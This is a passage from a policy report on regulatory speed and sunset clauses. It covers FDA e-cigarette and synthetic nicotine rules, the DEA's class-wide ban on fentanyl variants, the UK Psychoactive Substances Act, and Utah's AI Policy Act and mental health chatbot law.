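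The FDA's e-cigarette rule took effect in August 2016 and banned sales to anyone under 18, but the agency gave makers of existing products until September 2020, 49 months later, to justify keeping them on the market. Teenage use peaked during that period. Earlier enforcement might not have prevented this, but the FDA had the legal power to act against unauthorised products and chose not to use it.

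The agency says its later enforcement contributed to the decline. That is plausible, but the survey cannot separate the effect of enforcement from other causes. Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in December 2019, and the pandemic closed schools a few months later.

### Why the power could not reach synthetic nicotine

Chemists can make nicotine without tobacco, but this mattered little commercially until the FDA began to enforce its authorisation requirement. Puff Bar, a brand of disposable e-cigarettes popular with teenagers, stopped US sales in 2020 and resumed them early the next year with nicotine it described as tobacco-free.

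The FDA could decide which tobacco products the Act covered, but Congress had defined a tobacco product as one made or derived from tobacco. Synthetic nicotine is made in a laboratory without tobacco, so the FDA could not deem it covered. The definition also included the components and parts of a tobacco product, but a disposable device filled only with synthetic nicotine was not part of one. The agency might have tried the drug law again, since Sottera concerned nicotine from tobacco, but it would have had to prove that sellers intended their products to act as drugs.

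Congress closed the gap in March 2022 with a short provision in a large spending bill. The definition now also includes any product "containing nicotine from any source". The change took effect the following month, a little over a year after Puff Bar's return. That was about half the time the FDA's own rule had taken to go from draft to effect. As with the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes, lawmakers acted quickly partly because they could add the provision to a bill already under way.

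The wider definition still depends on a named chemical. Some manufacturers have begun using 6-methyl nicotine, a close relative of nicotine that may not count as nicotine. The FDA also cannot always enforce its rules against products that the definition does cover. Law360's *FDA Rule For Nicotine Pouches Likely Flawed, Judge Says* reports that a Florida federal court barred the agency in 2026 from stopping sales of one brand of synthetic nicotine pouches. The judge found that the FDA had probably broken the law by imposing expensive testing requirements without analysing their cost to small businesses.

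### Six million products and 45 authorisations

The FDA has received applications for more than six million e-cigarette products and had authorised 45 by May 2026, according to the Fifth Circuit's *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026). These figures make the agency look stricter than it has been, because each flavour and strength of a liquid can count as a separate product. A single company accounted for about 4.5 million of the products, and the FDA rejected its applications in 2021 because they lacked required paperwork.

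The FDA has refused more than 1.2 million flavoured products, about a fifth of the total. Under the Act, it must reject any new product unless selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". It has to weigh the chance that smokers will quit against the chance that non-smokers will start. The FDA considers fruit, sweet and menthol flavours riskier than tobacco flavour because they appeal more to teenagers. It therefore asks makers to show that a flavoured product helps adult smokers quit or switch more than a tobacco-flavoured one does (the comparative-efficacy standard).

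Few applicants have passed: the FDA had authorised six menthol products by July 2025, and in May 2026 it added four products from a company called Glas, including the first fruit-flavoured ones. But in a memo reported in ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026), the FDA acknowledged that the fruit-flavoured products were not significantly better than the tobacco-flavoured ones, so it is hard to see how they met the standard that other applicants had failed.

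In 2020 the FDA prioritised enforcement against flavoured cartridges such as Juul's, and teenagers switched to disposable devices, such as Elf Bar, that came in the same flavours. The FDA's authority covered both kinds of device, so the gap was in enforcement. The agency still counted as many as 2.55 million young users in 2022, and about 27% of the young people who reported using e-cigarettes that year used menthol ones.

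Many unauthorised products remain on sale, including illegal imports from China. In Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*, subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds, two large tobacco companies, complain that the FDA takes years longer than the 180 days the law allows to review their applications while those imports flood the market. NicQuid, a maker of nicotine liquids, applied in 2020, and the FDA refused its application in May 2024. Slow reviews put companies that apply at a disadvantage against those that ignore the law. In June 2026 the FDA proposed a rule to help it identify illegal foreign products.

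### Whether the FDA changed its demands unfairly

Before the 2020 deadline, the FDA suggested in its guidance that applicants would probably not need new long-term studies. The agency then refused products for lack of strong evidence comparing flavours, such as a randomised trial or a study that followed users over time. It had also called companies' plans to keep e-cigarettes away from minors "critical", but in some cases it did not read them, to save time.

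Two companies that sold flavoured e-cigarette liquids challenged the FDA's refusals in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The full court accused the FDA of a "regulatory switcheroo", as Howe recounts in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision in April 2025, in FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments. An agency that abandons a settled position must acknowledge and explain the change, but the justices found that the FDA had never taken a firm position on what studies it would require. National Law Review describes the FDA's guidance as ambiguous and full of caveats. The justices sent the question of the unread marketing plans back to the lower court.

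The ruling gives agencies a reason to write vague guidance, since a company cannot easily show that a regulator has broken a hedged promise. This is a drawback of applying a broad standard to products that regulators barely understand. The FDA could not know in 2019 exactly which evidence would matter, but applicants had to spend their money before it decided.

The justices did not decide whether the FDA should have invited public comment on its comparative test before applying it. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled in the NicQuid case that the FDA should have done so. Internal memos had told staff how to treat menthol products, and the judges found it implausible that more than a million refusals rested on the same facts. They concluded that the FDA was applying a general rule, which US administrative law required it to put through notice and comment. The FDA had argued that it assessed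 each application individually and could develop its standards case by case. The court set aside the refusals challenged in the case and told the agency to reconsider the rule, adopt it properly or find another lawful procedure.

### The constitutional challenge to the power

A trade association and Big Time Vapes, a small company that makes and sells e-liquids, challenged the deeming power itself. They argued that lawmakers must decide which products the law covers, and that Congress had improperly given that decision to the agency. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must provide an "intelligible principle" to guide such a choice.

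The Fifth Circuit rejected the challenge in June 2020. The judges found that Congress had stated its purpose of protecting public health and keeping tobacco from young people, had limited the power through the definition of a tobacco product, and had made many of the main regulatory decisions itself. They also had little precedent for striking the power down, because the Supreme Court had found only two delegations unconstitutional, both in 1935. Several justices had shown interest in reviving limits on delegation, but the judges declined to guess what the Supreme Court might do. The Fifth Circuit upheld the power again in *VDX Distro, Incorporated v. United States Food & Drug Administration* (2026).

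The legal definition of a tobacco product helped the regulator's power survive in court, but it also excluded synthetic nicotine. A legislature can set a wider limit, as Congress did in 2022, but a power with no limit would be much harder to defend.

### What the slow procedure was worth

The FDA's defenders can argue that the years before 2016 were useful because companies and health groups saw the draft, thousands of people commented, and courts could review the result. These protections matter when a rule can close down a business. The deeming rule is still in force after ten years of lawsuits, while the comparative-efficacy standard, which the agency developed through individual refusals and internal memos, has fared worse.

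The public part of the process accounts for less than a third of the delay in covering e-cigarettes. About 85 months passed between the Tobacco Control Act and the rule's effective date, and only 27 of them came after the FDA published a draft of the rule. The Sottera litigation took up some of the earlier period, but another 40 months passed between the court's ruling and the draft, with no formal chance for the public to comment. The FDA could have covered e-cigarettes years earlier without shortening the comment period or limiting court review. It could also have used the years after 2016 to consult on what applicants would have to prove.

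These protections are also weaker when the agency decides not to enforce a rule. In May 2026 the FDA announced that it would not prioritise action against certain unauthorised e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches whose makers had applications under review. The Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that the decision surprised senior officials in the agency's own tobacco centre. A coalition of health organisations, paediatricians and parents sued in July. They argue that the policy could keep thousands of products on sale indefinitely and that the FDA skipped notice and comment, according to Reuters' *US FDA sued for allowing unauthorized vaping products* (2026). The case is before the same Maryland court that struck down the 2017 policy. In October the maker of Naked 100, a brand of flavoured e-liquids, asked to join the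 case to defend the policy, warning that its products could otherwise disappear from shops.

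## Temporary bans on new fentanyl variants

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can temporarily ban a new drug 30 days after giving notice, whereas the FDA needed 27 months to turn its draft rule on e-cigarettes into a binding one. The DEA's ban lasts three years at most unless the agency or Congress makes it permanent. In February 2018 the DEA used this power against thousands of chemical relatives of the opioid fentanyl, including many that chemists may never have made. Congress extended that ban ten times and made it permanent in July 2025.

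### Changing a molecule to get round the list

Fentanyl is a synthetic painkiller 50 to 100 times stronger than morphine. Doctors use it for severe pain, so US law allows it on prescription. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five lists, called schedules. Schedule I has the strictest controls and contains drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin. The law allows people to handle these drugs only for approved research.

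The schedules name most drugs one at a time. A chemist can slightly alter a listed drug to make an unlisted one with a similar effect, and by the time the government lists it, traffickers may have moved on to another variant. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2018), the order that banned fentanyl variants as a class, describes this pattern. From 2015 the agency issued eight emergency orders against 17 fentanyl variants, and manufacturers abroad kept changing the molecule. US deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone rose from 5,544 in 2014 to 20,145 in the year to January 2017.

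Selling the new variants was often already a crime. Under a 1986 law, prosecutors can treat an unlisted drug as a Schedule I drug if it is an analogue of a listed one, meaning that its structure and effect are substantially similar, and the seller intends people to consume it. But they have to prove this again in every trial, often against the defendant's own experts. *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, mentions three cases about the same substance, which was unrelated to fentanyl. The substance counted as an analogue in two of the cases but not in the third.

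### What the emergency power leaves out

Congress created the temporary listing power in 1984 because permanent listing was too slow. The two procedures now differ as follows.

| | Permanent listing | Temporary listing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Eight factors, including the drug's effects on the body | Three factors: the pattern of abuse, its scale, and the risk to public health |
| Special finding | None | Listing is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety" |
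| Health department | Evaluates the drug and can veto the listing | Can comment but has no veto |
| Public | Can comment and ask for a hearing | Gets 30 days' notice |
| Courts | Hear direct appeals | Hear no direct appeals |
| Duration | No time limit | Two years, plus one if permanent proceedings are pending |

Permanent listing can take years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues*. Temporary listing has a 30-day notice period, but DEA officials told GAO that listing a single new variant typically took more than a year, partly because the agency first had to document the harm the variant was causing. Traffickers brought out more variants in the meantime.

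### Why the Supreme Court upheld the power

In the late 1980s federal agents found a working drug laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby. The government charged the couple with making "Euphoria", a drug that the DEA had listed temporarily. They argued that Congress had unconstitutionally let the attorney general decide what counts as a crime, a power he had passed on to the DEA. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in *Touby v. United States* (1991).

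The Toubys conceded that "imminent hazard" met the nondelegation doctrine's requirement of an intelligible principle. But they argued that rules that can send people to prison require more specific guidance from Congress. The Court did not decide whether they were right, because it found the statute specific enough to pass a stricter test. The statute required the attorney general to consider the three factors, give public notice, take account of the health secretary's comments, and find that the drug met the criteria for Schedule I.

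The couple also objected to the bar on appeals. The Court replied that the bar only delayed an appeal, by up to 18 months at that time, and that a defendant could still challenge the order at trial. Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, wrote separately that this opportunity was essential to his vote. Congress has since doubled the maximum length of a temporary ban, so the wait for a direct appeal can now last three years. A trial is also a poor substitute for an appeal, since a person has to risk prison to get a ruling.

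### Banning a whole class at once

The 2018 order describes a family of molecules instead of naming each one. It lists five kinds of change to fentanyl's structure and places any substance that results from one or more of them in Schedule I, unless the substance is already on a schedule by name or is an approved medicine. A laboratory can check whether a seized substance fits the description without testing its effects on the body.

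On 6 November 2017, the DEA notified the health department of the planned ban. The department did not object and knew of no medicine in development that the ban would affect. The DEA gave public notice on 29 December, and the order took effect 39 days later. From then on, a new variant within the class was illegal before anyone sold it, so its time to coverage was zero. The DEA publishes the names of variants as it finds them, but the ban also applies to variants it has not listed. DEA's *chemical names of previously controlled fentanyl related substances* (2019) named five variants that the order had already covered for more than a year.

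Covering the whole class took 25 to 37 months, depending on when in 2015 the count starts. It could have taken much less time, because the DEA borrowed its definition from the UK, which had controlled fentanyl variants as a class since 1986.

The order also stretched the limits that the Supreme Court had relied on in Touby. The DEA must consider a drug's history and current pattern of abuse. Euphoria was a single named drug, but the fentanyl order also covered drugs that nobody had made, which had no history or pattern of abuse to consider. The agency reasoned that molecules similar to fentanyl usually act like it, and that traffickers would go on making them. A defendant might have had a reasonable argument that the order went beyond the DEA's authority. That argument became much weaker in 2020, when Congress, which can list drugs without making any of these findings, extended the ban by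 statute.

Health officials told GAO that the definition should have required an opioid effect as well as a similar structure, to keep harmless substances out. DEA officials answered that nobody would then know whether a new variant was illegal until someone had tested it. Congress had used both structure and effect in 2012, when it banned synthetic cannabinoids. The EU AI Act's computing threshold reflects a similar choice to the DEA's, because people can apply it in advance even though it measures danger less closely than other tests might.

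### Ten extensions and a permanent law

The order was due to expire on 6 February 2020. The DEA could not make it permanent without an eight-factor evaluation of the class from the health department, and the DEA did not request one until that month. The assistant health secretary had already warned Congress that the class might be too large to evaluate. The department had not finished the evaluation as of March 2021.

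The time limit therefore worked as intended in one respect, because the DEA could not extend the ban by itself and the decision passed to Congress. On the day the order was due to lapse, Congress extended it to 6 May 2021 and told GAO to study the class ban before then. GAO published its review on 12 April, and Congress extended the ban again. That September the Biden administration recommended making it permanent, despite objections from groups such as the R Street Institute (2021), a think tank.

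The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* counts ten extensions of the temporary ban. The last nine covered less than 53 months, averaging just under six months each, and the final one was a section of a government funding law. President Trump signed the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), or HALT Fentanyl Act, on 16 July 2025, 11 weeks before that extension was due to expire.

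The first deadline led to a real review. Besides the GAO study, a working group from the health and justice departments and the White House drug policy office sent Congress recommendations in September 2019. The later extensions look more like routine renewals. In June 2025 the Research Service was still suggesting that Congress might require agencies to record which cases involved the class, because published sentencing figures had not shown this since 2020. Congress could have required those records at any of the extensions.

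The short extensions did give Congress time to argue about the terms. The working group wanted a permanent class ban, easier research, and a quick way to remove substances that turned out to be harmless. The HALT Fentanyl Act includes several of the group's research proposals. For example, it lets colleagues work under one researcher's registration and lets scientists continue a study after the drug involved is added to Schedule I.

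Congress left out the quick removal route, as the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) points out. The DEA can still remove a substance through its ordinary procedure, which requires a full evaluation by the health department. Each of the thousands of substances that entered Schedule I without an individual evaluation therefore needs one to be removed. The ban no longer has an expiry date, and the only study the Act requires is about research on fentanyl.

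### Fewer new variants, but more fentanyl

GAO counted 7,058 laboratory reports of unlisted fentanyl variants in 2016 and 2017, from drugs that police and other agencies had seized or bought undercover. In 2018 and 2019 it counted 787 reports of variants covered only by the class ban. The second count is 89% lower largely because it leaves out 5,065 reports of 11 variants that the DEA had listed by name shortly before the class order. With those included, the total is roughly 5,852, or 17% lower than in 2016 and 2017.

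The number of new variants is better evidence that the ban worked. The DEA identified 26 new variants in the 25 months before the order and 12 in the 30 months after it. The later variants were also rare. A single older variant appeared in 2,149 reports in 2016 and 2017, more than four times as many as all 12 later variants combined. The DEA considers the class ban the main reason for the decline.

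GAO did not test what caused the decline, and other causes are plausible. China, a major source of the variants, announced its own class ban, effective May 2019. Production was also shifting to Mexico. Border officers seized fentanyl or its variants from China 352 times in the 2018 fiscal year and ten times in the first ten months of fiscal 2020. Seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669 between the same periods.

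Total overdose deaths are a poor test of a ban on fentanyl variants, because fentanyl itself was already controlled and was becoming more common. Opponents of the ban still pointed to those deaths, and the R Street Institute concluded that the order had failed. More than 93,000 people died of overdoses in 2020, and over 60% of those deaths involved synthetic opioids, according to estimates cited by Human Rights Watch (2021). The US has no national count of deaths from the banned class. But the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that deaths involving fentanyl variants fell in 2018 while deaths involving fentanyl rose, possibly because traffickers returned to the original drug.

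### Prosecutions, research and harmless substances

Federal prosecutors had used the class ban in only eight cases by December 2020. Four involved people acting alone, and the other four involved street-level dealers who may have been part of larger organisations. Supporters can argue that a ban that deters people will produce few cases. The number is also low because dealers often sell mixtures, so prosecutors can charge them over a drug that is easier to deal with in court. In the 2019 fiscal year, at least 143 of 194 federal cases involving fentanyl variants also included another Schedule I drug.

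Civil rights groups worried that, under the class ban, prosecutors no longer had to prove that a substance acts like fentanyl. A 100-gram mixture containing any detectable amount of a fentanyl variant can bring a minimum sentence of ten years, and the HALT Fentanyl Act confirms that such minimums apply to the whole class. Rival bills would have exempted the class from some of these minimums. One bill would also have let courts resentence people if the substance in their case was later removed from Schedule I.

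Nobody knows how many harmless substances the class contains. By March 2021 the health department had assessed 15 substances in the class and found that all were active opioids with a high potential for abuse. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2021) then permanently listed ten members of the class by name. But the assessments are weak evidence about the thousands of other substances, because the DEA had asked for assessments of ones that had turned up in forensic laboratories, and traffickers have little reason to sell a drug that has no effect.

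The DEA has been wrong about similar molecules before. It temporarily listed two fentanyl variants in 1985 because of their structure, then removed them in 1986 after finding no evidence that people would abuse them. The agency sees this as proof that errors get corrected, and it excluded both from the 2018 class. But one organisation told GAO that at least three people were charged with Schedule I offences over one of these substances after 2018. Federal prosecutors had told GAO they were unlikely to charge anyone over an inactive member of the class.

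A class ban can also cover useful drugs. The DEA has listed by name 31 fentanyl variants that would otherwise fit the class definition, and five of them are in Schedule II because they have medical uses. One is remifentanil, which doctors use for pain relief during surgery. A comparable drug discovered today would start in Schedule I.

All 28 researchers who applied to study the class between February 2018 and January 2020 got permission. The DEA and FDA took a median of 56 days to process a complete application, and the slowest took 216. State and university approvals can push the total past a year. The DEA told GAO that the ban had not impeded research on the class, but its figures cover only people who applied. Several research organisations said that scientists, especially junior ones, choose other subjects to avoid the paperwork.

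### Opioids that the class does not cover

A definition based on fentanyl's structure cannot cover opioids with a different structure. The best-known examples are nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids, some of which are at least as strong as fentanyl. The DEA began listing nitazenes by name in 2020, as it had done with fentanyl variants before 2018. GAO counted only relatives of fentanyl, so its figures do not show whether the class ban pushed traffickers towards opioids outside the class.

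Congress could have defined the class by effect instead. A 2019 bill would have put drugs that activate the body's main opioid receptor into Schedule I, whatever their structure. This definition would cover nitazenes but also morphine, so the law would need exceptions for ordinary medicines.

### The UK's ban by effect

The UK went much further with the Psychoactive Substances Act, which took effect on 26 May 2016. According to the Home Office (2018), the UK's interior ministry, the Act bans the production, sale and supply of psychoactive substances for human consumption. It therefore covers a newly invented psychoactive drug even if it resembles no listed drug. The government does not have to show that a substance is harmful, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Have legislative changes curbed use of ‘legal highs’?*. Substances already banned under the older Misuse of Drugs Act stay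 under that law, and medicines, tobacco and caffeine are among the exemptions.

The Act mainly targeted "head shops" and websites that openly sold so-called legal highs. The official evaluation in November 2018 found that open sales in high-street shops had largely ended, but that street dealers were selling the drugs at higher prices and strengths (The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Sales of ‘legal highs’ move to streets following head shop closures*). Use among adults fell considerably, mainly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 took the drugs, according to a summary by UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. Use of synthetic cannabinoids remained high among homeless people and prisoners.

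New substances kept appearing, although the Act made them illegal to sell from the start. *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), by Transform, which campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, takes this as evidence that the "cat and mouse" game had continued. The continued appearance of new substances also weakens the DEA's claim that an advance ban removes the incentive to invent them. The British ban worked best on shops, which had addresses and something to lose. Most AI developers are in a similar position, though people who anonymously alter and share downloaded models are not.

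Unlike the Misuse of Drugs Act, the UK's Psychoactive Substances Act does not generally make it a crime to possess a drug for personal use. The Beckley Foundation's *A Response to the Government Review of the Blindly Misinformed Psychoactive Substances* (2018) calls this a mixed blessing at best. A US ban through Schedule I makes both unauthorised possession and sale illegal. The UK Act also had a review clause instead of an expiry date, so the government only had to report to Parliament after 30 months.

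## Utah's AI law with an expiry date

Utah's first AI law, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, took effect on 1 May 2024, and the chapter that created a state AI office was due to expire exactly a year later. In 2025 the legislature extended that chapter to July 2027. In the same session it passed a separate law on mental health chatbots, a product the European Commission later chose only to monitor. The new office's staff were planning a chatbot bill long before the expiry date came near, so the deadline may not have prompted that law.

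### What the 2024 Act did

Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), a business that breaks consumer protection law cannot defend itself by blaming generative AI, meaning software that produces unscripted, humanlike output. The Act also required businesses using such AI in dealings under state consumer law to disclose that it was a machine if a person asked. Members of licensed occupations, such as nurses and accountants, had to tell clients they were using it without being asked, aloud at the start of a conversation or in a message before a written exchange. The state's Division of Consumer Protection could impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

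The Act set up the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy inside the Department of Commerce and told it to run a "learning laboratory", a research programme on AI and the law. The Office picks a few topics and consults companies, academics and other agencies about them. Before 30 November each year, it reports to a legislative committee, including any laws it recommends. The Office cannot on its own extend the law to a new use of AI.

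The Office can, however, help relax a rule temporarily. A company whose product conflicts with a state rule can apply for a regulatory mitigation agreement, which may reduce fines or give the company time to correct a breach before any penalty. The company must show that it has the expertise and money to test the product responsibly, that consumers could benefit substantially, and that it has a plan to monitor the risks. Under the 2024 Act, an agreement lasted up to 12 months, with one possible extension of the same length.

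ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app, signed the first agreement. According to TechBuzz News (2024), the company got 30 days to correct any instance of its chatbot providing therapy that requires a professional license. In return, it needed a procedure for referring severe cases to trusted adults.

The sunset clause applied only to the chapter on the Office and its laboratory. The disclosure duties, in another chapter, had no expiry date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* says that the whole Act was set to lapse on 7 May 2025, but the Act's text gives 1 May and names only the Office's chapter. Scheduled repeals are routine in Utah. The Utah Code's *Legislative Oversight and Sunset Act* sets them even for uncontroversial bodies such as the state's museums advisory board, so the date may reflect legislative habit as much as any plan for AI.

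### How the Office came to study mental health chatbots

Zach Boyd, a mathematics professor on leave from Brigham Young University, became the Office's first director. Soon after it opened, he was planning a bill on mental health chatbots, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare*. Diagnosing depression requires a licence in Utah, and Boyd thought a company whose chatbot did so was possibly, perhaps even probably, already breaking the law. He considered the chatbots "really unreliable" but saw advantages in a service that people could afford and use in the middle of the night.

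The Utah Office of AI Policy's *August Business and Labor Interim Committee Briefing* (2024) lists four criteria for choosing a topic: whether it raised substantive AI issues, whether it mattered locally, whether the Office had the resources to study it, and whether it could realistically lead to new rules. Mental health met all four. Utah had a shortage of mental health services and a sustained rise in problems among young people.

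The Office surveyed therapists and reported that 16% used AI tools in their practice, 15% had clients who used AI for their mental health, and 5% had clients who reported harm from it. The briefing does not give the number of respondents or describe the harms, so the survey is better evidence that people were using these products than of how dangerous they were.

Staff then had to decide what kind of product a therapy chatbot is. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Business and Labor Interim Committee Briefing* (2024) compares three ways to regulate one. The state could license it like a human therapist, who needs training and supervision, treat it as a medical device, with clinical trials and monitoring after sale, or treat it as ordinary software, which mostly follows its industry's own practices. The EU AI Act's drafters had faced the same difficulty with general-purpose models, but Utah had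 staff whose job was to work on the question before a bill was introduced.

### What the chatbot law requires

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) took effect on 7 May 2025 and has no expiry date. It applies to a chatbot if its conversations resemble those with a licensed therapist, and if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. It does not apply to scripted tools such as guided meditations, or to software that only connects people with a human therapist.

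The supplier of such a chatbot has three main duties:

- Privacy: it may not sell or share what users type or their identifiable health information, with narrow exceptions, such as a request from a doctor to which the user consents.
- Advertising: it must label any advertisement in a conversation and disclose its business ties to the advertiser. It may not use what a user types to choose or tailor advertisements for other products.
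- Disclosure: the chatbot must identify itself as AI before a user's first access, at the next conversation after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks.

The Division can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can order it to repay money to consumers.

The statute also gives suppliers a defence if the state accuses them of breaking its professional licensing law, for example by practising without a licence. To use it, a supplier must file a written safety policy with the state's Division of Professional Licensing and follow it. The policy must cover, among other things, testing to check that the chatbot poses no greater risk than a licensed therapist would, a way for users to report harmful conversations, and an immediate response when someone is in physical danger.

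The defence contains most of the rules about safety, but it is optional. The table compares the law with proposals in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024).

| The Office's proposal | The 2025 statute |
|---|---|
| Ban the sale of transcripts and client data | Binding duty |
| Restrict advertising | Binding duty |
| Put users' wellbeing before engagement | Condition of the optional defence |
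| Explain the app's abilities, limits and purpose | Condition of the optional defence |
| Third-party safety audit, for developers seeking legal protection | Regular objective reviews, with outside audits optional |
| Human oversight until safety is established, for the same developers | Not required, though therapists must take part in development and review |

A supplier that chooses not to use the defence must still protect users' data and tell them they are talking to a machine, but the chatbot law does not require it to test the quality of the advice or plan for suicidal users. Other laws, including the licensing law, may also apply.

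The law took effect nine months after the Office told legislators that therapists' clients were reporting harm. The gap is about 25 months if it starts in March 2023, when the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the first well-documented case, the suicide of a man who had confided in a chatbot for weeks.

Even that figure may be generous. The Office's year-end report cites a suicide linked to Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, as evidence of rising harm. The statute may not cover such an app, since its supplier can argue that it offers entertainment and that no reasonable person would mistake it for therapy. In February 2026, state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a substitute bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), which would regulate companion chatbots directly and add safety requirements for those that serve minors.

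### The extension and the narrower disclosure duty

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), a very short bill, extended the Office's life by changing the chapter's repeal date to 1 July 2027, without changing the chapter's contents. AGORA's *Utah S.B. 332 (Artificial Intelligence Revisions)* (2025) dates the bill's proposal to 24 February and its enactment to 25 March, five weeks before the Office was due to close.

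The bill's default effective date was 7 May, six days after the chapter would have expired, and it is doubtful whether changing the repeal date of a chapter that no longer existed would have revived it. The drafters therefore added that the extension would take effect on the governor's approval if two-thirds of the members of each house voted for it. The sunset clause thus raised the majority needed to keep the Office running without a break.

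A second bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), contained the same extension and rewrote the disclosure duties. A consumer now has to make a "clear and unambiguous request" before a business must say whether AI is involved. Licensed professionals have to volunteer this only in "high-risk" interactions, which include collecting health, financial or biometric data and giving personal advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. A business avoids enforcement of these duties if its AI identifies itself as AI at the start and throughout the interaction.

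The same bill let the Division of Consumer Protection add "other applications" to the high-risk definition by rule. The bill does not limit this power to listed areas or require the Division to compare dangers, so the power is formally wider than the European Commission's power over the EU's high-risk list. But an addition would only make licensed professionals disclose their use of AI in more situations. The Division could not use this power to ban a product or require safety testing.

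### What changed in 2026

The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) left the repeal date at 1 July 2027 but let the Office sign joint interpretation agreements, in which it and another agency clarify how an existing law applies to a company's AI. The Office may now extend any agreement twice instead of once, for a total of three years, and must regularly audit the company's use of AI while the agreement lasts.

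Legislators also repealed a section that had required participants to report consumer harm and privacy breaches to the Office immediately. Each agreement must now set its own reporting requirements. That could produce better information, because the Office can ask for figures suited to the product. But whether an unexpected harm is reported promptly now depends on what the parties negotiated.

Most of the agreements concern medicine. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes trials in which software from Doctronic and two other companies renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. At first, a doctor reviews every renewal. Once a company meets its benchmarks, its software can send renewals straight to a pharmacist. Doctronic's requirement for this second phase was originally 250 prescriptions in total, but the Office changed it to 250 in each group of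 medicines and removed two drugs from the list. The state's Medical Board has raised concerns about how the Office supervises these trials.

The head of the agency that regulates the field must sign each agreement, and patients keep their right to sue. The Office says the trials are mainly meant to gather evidence about whether a rule should change. The trials loosen rules, so they do not cover new harms, though regulators may learn of a problem from them before the product is in general use.

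Utah also passed a law on deepfakes in its 2026 session. Governor Spencer Cox signed House Bill 276 on 24 March, according to the Utah Governor's Office's *Gov. Cox signs 47 bills in the 2026 General Legislative Session* (2026). The law lets people take legal action over intimate AI images of them made without their consent, and it requires provenance data that help viewers check where a picture or video came from. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Work* says the Office's 2025 study of provenance methods helped inform the law.

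### Whether the deadline produced the new coverage

The expiry date probably had some influence on the chatbot law. An office due to expire in a year has good reason to choose a topic that can lead to legislation quickly, and a realistic chance of legislation was one of the Office's criteria for choosing topics. The 2025 session was the last regular session before the expiry date, so staff who wanted to show results had to do so then. But the Act also required a report with recommendations every November, so proposals on chatbots would have reached the 2025 session even if the Office had been permanent.

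Legislators also did not have to connect the two decisions. They could have renewed the Office by changing one date and passed nothing on chatbots, or passed the chatbot law and let the Office close. The disclosure duty, which they rewrote, was not about to expire. The approaching date may have drawn their attention to the whole Act, since one bill contained both the extension and the rewrite. If so, the date helped to narrow that duty as well as to add new ones.

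The deepfake law followed the same route, but with no deadline close by. The Office chose a subject, studied it and passed its findings to legislators, who acted 15 months before the next repeal date. Two laws are a small sample, but the Office had studied the subject of both, and only one came just before an expiry date.

The Office's influence is less certain. The claim that its work "helped inform" both laws comes from the Office itself. Nevada and Illinois also restricted AI therapy in 2025, according to a summary of state laws by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board. Neither state had an AI policy act about to expire, so public concern about these products was evidently enough to produce legislation there. Two Utah legislators, Kirk Cullimore and Jefferson Moss, sponsored the 2024 Act, the chatbot law and both extension bills, and they might have acted on chatbots anyway.

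The Office's contribution is clearest in the content of Utah's chatbot law, which combines data protection with a defence for careful developers, much as the Office had proposed. Nevada and Illinois chose prohibitions instead. The Office's staff of four or five ran a survey and several rounds of consultation in a few months. A legislature that wants to notice new uses of AI could fund the same work without threatening to close the office that does it.

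### Fifty years of sunset laws

States have used expiry dates widely before. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by Common Cause, a group that lobbies for more accountable government. The law set dates for abolishing regulatory boards unless legislators reviewed them and voted to keep them. About three dozen states had similar laws by the early 1980s.

Supporters expected the laws to close many unnecessary agencies. Richard Kearney, a political scientist who surveyed the states' experience in *Public Administration Review* in 1990, found that closures were uncommon and mostly affected minor bodies. Reviews more often changed how an agency worked. They also took a lot of staff time. Closing a small licensing board saved little money, and Colorado's first round of reviews cost more than it saved.

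About a dozen states had repealed or suspended their programmes by 1990. Legislators found the reviews slow and unrewarding, and the affected industries and professions lobbied hard over each one. Texas kept its programme and gave it a commission with permanent staff. The commission reports savings well above its costs, though these are its own estimates and include changes the legislature might have made without a sunset date. As in Utah, the date guarantees a decision, but its quality depends on whether someone has done the research.

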